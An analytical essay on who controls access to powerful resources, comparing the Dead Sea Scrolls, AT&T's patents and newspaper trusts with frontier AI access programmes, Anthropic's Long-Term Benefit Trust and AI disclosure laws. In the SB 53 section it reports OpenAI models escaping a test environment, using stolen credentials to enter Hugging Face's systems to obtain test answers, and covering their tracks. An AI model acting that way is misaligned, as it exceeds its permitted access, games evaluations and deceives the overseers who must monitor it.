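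Scholars still needed the custodians' help after the custodians lost control of access to the manuscripts. Schiffman found the Huntington's microfilms too poor for serious research. Scholars got good images in 1993, when the Dutch publisher Brill issued a set with the Authority's cooperation. Even when a rule forces a holder to open a collection, users may still depend on the holder for a usable copy.

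The scroll editors were only partly private. They had a private owner's discretion, but under a public grant. Jordan granted their monopoly, an Israeli agency confirmed later chief editors, and the same agency threatened the Huntington on the team's behalf. The editors therefore had a forum to answer to, the Antiquities Authority, which received timetables and eventually replaced the chief editor. But the Authority and its predecessor made little use of this power for over twenty years. The Huntington, a private library, then gave the access that the Authority would not, and it could do so only because a donor's quarrel had left a spare copy outside the Authority's control.

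### Who owns a reconstructed text

Once the photographs were public, the dispute moved from access to copyright. Elisha Qimron, of Ben-Gurion University, had spent eleven years on a text known as the Halakhic Letter or MMT, a statement of the scroll community's views on Jewish law. He pieced it together from roughly 70 fragments and, according to expert witnesses, had to reconstruct about 40 per cent of the wording. In 1991 Shanks printed this reconstruction in the society's book of photographs without telling him.

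Qimron sued in Jerusalem, and the trial court awarded him $44,000, according to JTA's *Reconstruction of an ancient text entitled to copyright court rules* (1993). Israel's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling in 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Sea Scrolls Scholar Wins Copyright Case* reported that the judges held the work was not mechanical, because Qimron had used his expertise and imagination and chosen between possible readings. Shanks and his society had to pay about $50,000.

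The legal paper *The Dead Sea Scrolls Case* argues that the court misread the requirement of originality and in effect rewarded labour. Oddly, under the court's reasoning, Qimron's claim to have written something new is strongest where he guessed wrong, because any gap he filled correctly contains the words of an author who died two thousand years ago. Still, few scholars would spend eleven years on such a reconstruction if anyone could reprint it without permission or credit.

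The claim hampered other scholars. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Strata* reports that Geza Vermes left MMT out of the 1995 edition of his widely used English translation of the scrolls because of the lawsuit, and that Qimron threatened to sue Wacholder and Abegg. The society had lost the case and had reason to stress the damage. It also reported a lawyer's view that the Supreme Court's opinion implied that scholars could use the reconstruction in their own research as "fair use". On that reading, the eight-year lawsuit ended in a sensible rule that lets anyone study the text but bars rival publishers from reprinting it whole.

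### The telephone company's patents

A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention and in return lets them forbid others to use it for a limited time. A compulsory licence removes that power by letting others use the invention on set terms. The best-measured example involves the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose Bell System ran most of the US telephone network and whose research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor.

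In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T to separate it from its subsidiary, Western Electric, alleging that AT&T shut other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment by buying almost everything from Western Electric. The consent decree that settled the case in January 1956 let AT&T keep the subsidiary. It required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge to any applicant, except three large electrical firms that already exchanged licences with it, and to license later patents at reasonable royalties, which a court would set if the parties could not agree. The decree also kept AT&T out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

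*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) measured the decree's effect on later invention. The decree opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent of all unexpired patents in the country. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so citations by other companies show roughly how much follow-on invention a patent has produced. The economists compared each Bell patent with patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups moved together until the decree. Afterwards, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17 per cent more than would be expected from the comparison, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

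The economists found no effect within telecommunications, so the whole increase came from other industries. They argue that Bell still controlled the telephone market, so a newcomer could use its patents to design a better switch but had hardly anyone to sell it to. In other industries, newcomers could find buyers and knew that the decree barred Bell from entering their markets. That ban may therefore account for some of the measured benefit.

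The usual objection to compulsory licences is that companies will invent less if they expect to lose control of their inventions. This risk was unusually small for Bell, a regulated monopoly that could recover research costs through telephone charges. It is far greater for an AI developer that borrows heavily to train each model. The telecommunications result also suggests that a right to use a developer's model will do little for a start-up that can reach customers only through that developer's own products or those of its cloud partners.

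### When access is dangerous

The scroll editors predicted nothing worse from open access than bad scholarship, which other scholars could correct. The analogy with AI fails here because some AI models can help an attacker as readily as a defender. Even a developer with no selfish motive therefore has good reason to refuse people access, which rules out the remedy that worked in 1991, giving everything to everyone.

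Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 it published a 244-page account of the model but did not put it on general sale, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* calls a first for the company. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if they were on an approved list, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software.

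The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries because it judged that an attack on their software could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. The original group had included few organisations from industries such as power, water and healthcare. For some weeks, the hypothetical developer that alone can find the flaws in hospital software was therefore close to a real case, and most of the healthcare sector had to wait for access.

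Anthropic limited access because, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such capabilities to defend themselves. About 200 had them, or at most one in a thousand.

Access had widened by November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access through separate verification programmes. Everyone else can buy Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Vetted customers pay from $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million received, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. In September, OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity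 capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic's system is much better than the scroll editors'. Anthropic published its reasons and described the kinds of organisation it wanted. It sells a restricted version to the public and gave more users access within months. It also has less time to abuse its position. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June.

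Even so, archivists have learned to distrust selective access. Hodson describes how Sigmund Freud's daughter refused to give a researcher copies of some letters. He got them by asking a more respected scholar to request them. An approved Mythos customer could similarly pass on what the model finds to someone without access, which is presumably one reason Anthropic monitors use. Hodson also quotes an archivist's warning that a system is open to "flagrant abuse" once its keepers begin judging which researchers deserve help. Anthropic has to make such judgements about companies that may be its customers, suppliers or competitors, and Amazon, one of the original partners, is all three.

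### Findings that nobody else may read

A model's discoveries raise the same problem as the model itself. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Neither threatened a system in use. Publication is meant to let people respond to such findings, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported.

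By December the companies were more guarded. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

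Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If so, secrecy can only delay their spread, and its value depends on what people do during the delay.

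The case for a temporary restriction is strong, and far stronger than it was for the scrolls, because an attacker can exploit a weak cipher as soon as the method is public, while banks and governments take years to replace one. But cryptographers without access can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, and they will struggle to design replacements that resist an attack they have never seen. People who work in software security partly solve this problem with fixed deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. A cipher would need a much longer period. In the meantime, the companies could tell standards bodies which methods to abandon and show the attacks to a few outside specialists.

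### Who can appeal a refusal

The arrangements differ most in who settles a dispute.

| Holding | Who may use it | Terms | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastic books after 1212 | People in need of them | Often a pledge of equal value | The abbot |
| Paris exemplars | Masters and students | Listed rent per section | The university |
| Presidential records since 1981 | Anyone, after 5 to 12 years | Set by law | The Archivist, with written reasons |
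| Scrolls before September 1991 | Assigned editors and people they approved | The editors' permission | The editors, under a state agency |
| Bell patents after 1956 | Almost any applicant | Free, or a reasonable royalty | A federal court |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Anthropic's prices and monitoring | Anthropic |

In its announcements, Anthropic explains how to apply for Mythos but mentions no way to appeal a rejection. A hospital supplier that fails the vetting can apply again, use the restricted model or try OpenAI. American antitrust law is unlikely to help it, because a company acting alone may usually choose its customers, whereas the members of the Associated Press had combined to keep rivals out. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing would make judges into central planners who set prices and quantities, a role for which they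 were poorly suited.

An appeal does not have to go that far. Anthropic could publish its criteria, tell a refused applicant which one it had failed, and let someone outside the sales and security teams reconsider the decision by a deadline, much as the Archivist must. Too much detail would teach attackers how to pass the vetting, but telling a company that it does not meet the security requirements would reveal very little. The reviewer could see any confidential details. Anthropic might also fairly refuse applicants when it is short of computing power, since serving a model, unlike lending a photograph, costs money every time. It should at least tell applicants whether it refused them as a danger or for lack of capacity.

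An appeal of this kind would protect only applicants. Patients whose hospital never applied have no decision to appeal, but the developer's ranking of whole sectors affects them, so someone outside the company would have to review that ranking. A government agency could do it, but that would give officials a say over an AI company's customers, as they had in June when Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and then approved its return for a set of American organisations. Someone else would have to appoint and pay a reviewer independent of both the company and the government.

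## Trustees with power over the owners

A reviewer who works for neither the company nor the government needs some legal power over the company, or its managers can ignore the review. One way to provide it is to take a power that owners normally keep, such as choosing the editor or electing the directors, and give it to trustees, meaning people who hold it for a stated purpose and won't profit from how they use it. Newspapers, an ice cream maker and two frontier AI developers have tried this.

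How much trustees' power over an owner matters depends on who appoints them, what they can do, who can remove or overrule them, and whether they have ever used that power against the owner.

### The independent directors of The Times

Rupert Murdoch gave the trade secretary binding promises, called undertakings, so that he could buy The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981 without an inquiry. Editors would decide their papers' political line, and Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss an editor without the consent of a majority of the company's independent national directors. He also could not fill that group with allies, because its existing members had to approve each new one.

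Harold Evans moved from The Sunday Times to edit The Times under these terms. He and Murdoch quarrelled over money and politics, and in March 1982, after about a year, Murdoch asked him to resign. Evans held out for about a week, then left, and later accused Murdoch of breaking the undertakings. Murdoch said that the staff had been in revolt, and some senior journalists did want a new editor. The independent directors could have blocked a dismissal, but they never had to rule because Evans resigned, which needed nobody's consent.

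Murdoch accepted a similar committee in 2007, when he bought the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. The paper's top editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned within months of the takeover, and the committee found out too late to object.

The London directors once publicly resisted the owner's choice of editor. James Harding resigned as editor of The Times in December 2012 after learning that Murdoch wanted someone else. The company chose John Witherow, but the directors withheld their approval because they worried that the company meant to merge the two papers. Witherow was acting editor until they gave way in September 2013.

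Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, released Murdoch's company from the undertakings in February 2022. The company had argued, correctly, that the newspaper market had changed greatly since 1981. But ministers can release a company from a promise made to them whenever they choose, and the editors and readers whom the undertakings protected had no right to enforce them.

### Newspapers that a trust owns

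The Guardian's trustees are its owners. John Scott, whose family owned the paper, gave up his shares to a trust in 1936, partly because the deaths of his father and brother in a single year had shown how easily inheritance tax could force a sale. The Scott Trust Limited, a company with the same purpose, replaced the trust in 2008. Its members appoint the editor, choose their own successors and cannot pay themselves dividends.

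The trust has prevailed over the paper's management. In 1966 the company's chairman, Laurence Scott, wanted to merge the Guardian with The Times, but the editor and the trust's chairman opposed the merger and it did not happen. The trust could also afford to hold firm in later years, when the paper lost money. In 2014 the group sold its stake in Auto Trader, a car sales business, for more than £600 million, and the proceeds help to cover losses that the trust would otherwise have to ask investors to fund.

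But trustees who choose their own successors answer mainly to each other. In December 2024 the Scott Trust approved the sale of The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to the start-up Tortoise Media. Journalists at both papers went on strike against the sale, but it went ahead.

The New York Times combines a trust with outside shareholders. A trust controlled by the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds most of the Class B shares, which elect about 70 per cent of the board. The trustees must protect the paper's independence, but they belong to the family that profits from it, so they only partly fit the definition of a trustee used here. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley fund campaigned against the arrangement, and holders of 42 per cent of the ordinary shares withheld their votes from the directors those shares elect. The family kept control and the fund sold its stake. The trust protects the paper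 from investors but not from the family.

### A board that Meta created to judge Meta

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta set up a trust in October 2019 and gave it $130 million so that the board would not depend on the company for its annual budget. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs, who helped pick the other members. The trustees handle later appointments and cannot remove members because of how they vote.

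Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also reply to the board's policy recommendations, but may reject them. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but told Meta it couldn't leave the suspension open-ended. Meta then set a limit of two years. This was a success by the standards of a voluntary body, because a powerful company explained itself and changed a decision.

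The board has much less influence over the rules themselves. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board. In April the board criticised the haste of the changes but could not reverse them.

Under the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2023) published with its amendments, the trustees could change the terms only with the consent of both Meta and a professional trust company. This stops the trustees from spending the money on something else, but it also means they can't widen the board's powers, for example to cover how Meta's AI models behave, unless Meta agrees.

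### Guardians who lost

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had much more independent guardians. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper on the case by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli manufacturer. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by $20 billion or more over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

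Some of the fall in value had other causes, including Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK. Fried and Reiter's main point, which doesn't depend on the amount, is that the directors could make a decision that the owner could not tolerate, and the owner found a way around them.

The paper applies the same argument to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. The directors of the non-profit owed their duty to its mission of building AI that benefits humanity, controlled the subsidiary, and chose their own successors. No investor could remove them. When they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and this forced the directors to take him back. Most of the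 directors who had dismissed him left.

The directors had full legal power, but they gave the staff almost no explanation and had no plan for losing them. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Accounts differ on whether the directors acted because of safety concerns. Gioino writes that safety was reportedly part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by the new board to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concern about product safety, though OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. The two explanations are related, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether the products are safe. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

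Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it, because the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety had left. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the directors had kept quiet.

Gioino reports that only three firms have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show that the arrangement usually fails, and the count leaves out similar ones, such as the Danish foundations that control several large companies that also have ordinary shareholders. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds most of the votes at the drug maker Novo Nordisk, forced out the chair and six other directors, and the decision stood. But the foundation also owns more than a quarter of the company and wanted it to compete harder, so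 investors had less reason to resist.

### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI could not simply discard its non-profit, because American states protect money given to charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge any restructuring in court. Their conditions became part of the deal that OpenAI completed in October 2025.

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even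 when OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings.

The committee therefore has stop authority. Few other bodies at a frontier AI developer have anything as direct.

Fried doubts that much has changed. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the directors are mostly overseeing themselves, and Fried says that Altman selected them. The attorneys general partly anticipated this, but they required only that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, be off the company's board within a year. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

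Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued to enforce its purpose from outside. He argued that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable mission that the money was for. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in California ruled against him because he had sued too late. The merits remain undecided, and only a successful appeal could reopen them. Musk was poorly placed to represent the public because he owns a competitor, but the case shows how hard it is for anyone other than an attorney general to enforce a charity's purpose.

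### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of share. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as the company's lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and now choose their successors after consulting the company. They can ask Anthropic for information, though it can refuse, for example to protect customers' secrets.

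Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the economic reason for the arrangement. The general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over the costs it imposes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can consider the public, but shareholders would still elect and remove them and could sue them, which would give the directors every incentive to put shareholders first. The trust is meant to change that incentive, and Anthropic expected it to concentrate on extreme risks and stay out of ordinary business.

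In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the prospectus added a second centre of control, a special share for the founders. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven versions and found no such share in the first draft. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) had reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company wanted to balance the trust's powers and protect the founders, whose stakes had become small, from outside shareholders.

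The plan has five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, capped at 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
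| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

General votes cover most questions that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If a fraction *a* of the Class A votes supports a proposal, its total is

50.1 + 49.9*a* per cent if the founders' share supports it, and 49.9*a* per cent if the founders' share opposes it.

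The first is above half even when *a* is zero, and the second is below half even when *a* is one. Public investors therefore cannot pass or block a proposal against the founders' wishes. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide. If no four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public decides.

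The founders keep this power with about a tenth of the company's shares. Their holdings in the revised prospectus, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists, add up to about 1.7 billion shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2 per cent of the company but still 50.1 per cent of the votes.

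The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been members of their holding company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Staggered terms slow new shareholders' efforts to take over a board.

Anthropic told investors that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. A group of seven is a better safeguard than one person with control, such as Mark Zuckerberg, because four of them have to agree. But the seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and the group has worked together for years.

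### What the trust can do

The trust can change who sits on the board but has no direct power over the company's managers. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The directors it elects would have to do that. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

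The directors elected by the trust were also not a majority of the board in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the seven board seats as of 7 October. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one had been empty since a director resigned in May. The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie in most cases. The trust could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat.

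Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust's directors time to object. Under Anthropic's revised safety policy, the trust must approve some of the company's risk reports. Normally the chief executive and a safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies' AI already creates, both the board and the trust have to approve it (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

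It makes sense to require the trust's approval when managers justify a release by arguing that "someone else will do it anyway", because competitors can always use that excuse and the trustees do not profit from the release. But the trust's approval is needed only for that argument, and the managers who write the report justifying the release have a strong influence on which argument it uses.

Little is known about how the trustees have used their position. Weinberg and Pau's source said that trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, often attend board meetings and give advice on policy and safety. The trust's most visible decisions are board appointments. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He now serves on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust also appears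 to have chosen. No dispute between the trust and the company has become public. That could mean that Anthropic listens to its trustees, or that they have never asked for anything it was reluctant to give.

Only one of the five founding trustees remains, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees can hire experts, but they have to recognize when they need advice.

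Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions. Still, an overseer who may later work for the company has a reason not to annoy it. Regulators often have to wait before joining a company they have supervised, and Anthropic could apply the same rule to its trustees.

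### Who can overrule the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust included a "failsafe" that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time. In 2024 the website AI Lab Watch published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the trust's powers in the company's charter also required the approval of three-quarters of the board. This gave the trust protection once it elected most of the directors, but the trust agreement was still secret.

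Fried considers the failsafe the best part of the design because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company in the direction they want but stop short of a disaster like the one at OpenAI. Someone who wants the trust to stop a profitable but dangerous release will see the failsafe as a flaw. Both sides are right that it restrains trustees, but they disagree about whether reckless trustees or reckless investors are the greater danger.

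Fried made that argument in June, before the founders' share became public, and the share changes who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can do so together. Public investors, with at most 49.9 per cent of the general votes, cannot do so alone. So the trustees now have less to fear from public investors and more to fear from the people they oversee. The founders do need the employees' support, but OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's staff might well do the same.

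The trust still has some use, because removing it would embarrass the founders, who created it, especially in the middle of an argument about safety. Anthropic's rivals would use the removal against the company, and some of its staff joined because of its reputation. But Anthropic would face these ordinary pressures of publicity and the labour market even without a trust.

### Who can enforce the purpose

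The trust agreement, which Anthropic published with its prospectus, restricts who may take the trustees to court for neglecting their duty. Sharma reports that outside shareholders must have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported, a tenth of the whole company would be worth $150 billion. The required stake would be worth less, because shares without votes do not count, but still tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.

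Shareholders have another route. Delaware law lets an investor with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public interest. Directors can easily meet this standard, though, because they only need to be well informed, have no personal conflict of interest and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. The law gives the public no right to sue, so someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted attack couldn't use either route without first buying shares.

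At OpenAI, the attorneys general can go to court because a charity controls the company. Delaware's law for trusts like Anthropic's covers noncharitable purposes and leaves enforcement mostly to the people named in the trust agreement. Meta's Oversight Board has the same kind of trust. This arrangement spared Anthropic the legal trouble OpenAI had when it wanted to change its structure, but it also left Anthropic without a public official who could object.

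Michael Hiltzik complains in his L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that ordinary shareholders will have to trust the founders to do the right thing. For anyone worried about safety, that is partly an advantage, because shareholders who could outvote the founders would mostly want faster growth. The New York Times and the Guardian show that insulation from investors can last for generations.

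But a company whose trustees are insulated from shareholders still needs money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and those bills would continue during a delay. Sharma suggests that a company calculate the cost of a 90-day pause before approving a launch, so that its directors know whether they can afford to use their power. The Scott Trust could resist pressure because it had an endowment, and an AI developer would need something similar.

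The strongest case for the trust is that it lets people with no shares choose most of Anthropic's directors, while only the owners can do this at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Its main defect is that the people it oversees can help overrule it, and the people it is supposed to protect cannot make it act. Anthropic could fix part of this and keep the trust by letting a court-appointed representative of the public sue to enforce the purpose. It could also require the founders to publish their reasons and wait, perhaps for 60 days, before any vote to overrule the trustees takes effect.

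## Disclosure by companies and by their staff

If Anthropic's founders had to publish their reasons before overruling the trust, the public would learn those reasons but have no vote on the decision. Many laws on food, pollution and finance similarly require companies to publish certain facts and leave it to others to act on them.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the American policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe how disclosure is supposed to work. A company publishes facts in a standard form. Buyers, workers or investors notice the facts, understand them and choose differently. The company sees why it is losing or gaining business and changes what it does. Fung, Graham and Weil concluded that disclosure works best when the facts reach people when they are choosing, in a form that takes little effort to use.

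The hygiene grades that Los Angeles County put in restaurant windows from 1998 seemed to be a success for disclosure. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. But when Daniel Ho and two colleagues repeated the analysis with better data in 2019, the effect disappeared. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades were introduced, and nearby counties that changed nothing saw the same fall in illness afterwards. Even when disclosure is this easy for customers to see, it is hard to prove that it made anyone safer.

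### Where the chain breaks for AI

Diners protect their own health by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but a business choosing between AI models has much less reason to care how each one scored on a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, because the danger falls mostly on people who aren't choosing a model. Developers also pick their own tests and describe the results in their own words, so even a conscientious buyer would struggle to compare two models.

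Legislators, regulators, researchers and journalists are more promising readers, because they can turn facts into rules or bad publicity. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that transparency laws should come first because they would produce the evidence lawmakers need to write stricter rules without creating "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that the timetable was impossible. Amodei expected very powerful AI within one or two years, but California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a light transparency law.

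That objection now holds only in part. California's governor signed two more AI laws in September 2026, less than a year after the transparency law, and convened experts to recommend how to strengthen the existing ones. But the new laws regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

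### What three sets of rules require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law lets them publish this report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

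The public sees much less of what happens inside the company. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public gets an anonymized annual summary.

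SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test they were taking. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks that summer, so this category might apply, but the developer makes the first judgement. If OpenAI filed a report, the law keeps it secret.

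New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is quite different from the bill that legislators passed in June 2025. That bill would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the text with one close to California's law and dropped the ban.

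The New York version is stricter in some details. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts this difference with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Developers also need approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to follow any schedule for internal risk summaries other than every three months. The department can also write further rules.

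New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. Under the State Senate's *S. 8828*, a privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, but a publicly traded company need name only holders of 50 per cent or more. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes but not of its shares, so whether Meta would have to name him depends on how the office interprets the word "interest". Omitting him would matter little because stock market filings already disclose his position, but the rule shows that an ownership disclosure requirement can easily miss who controls a company.

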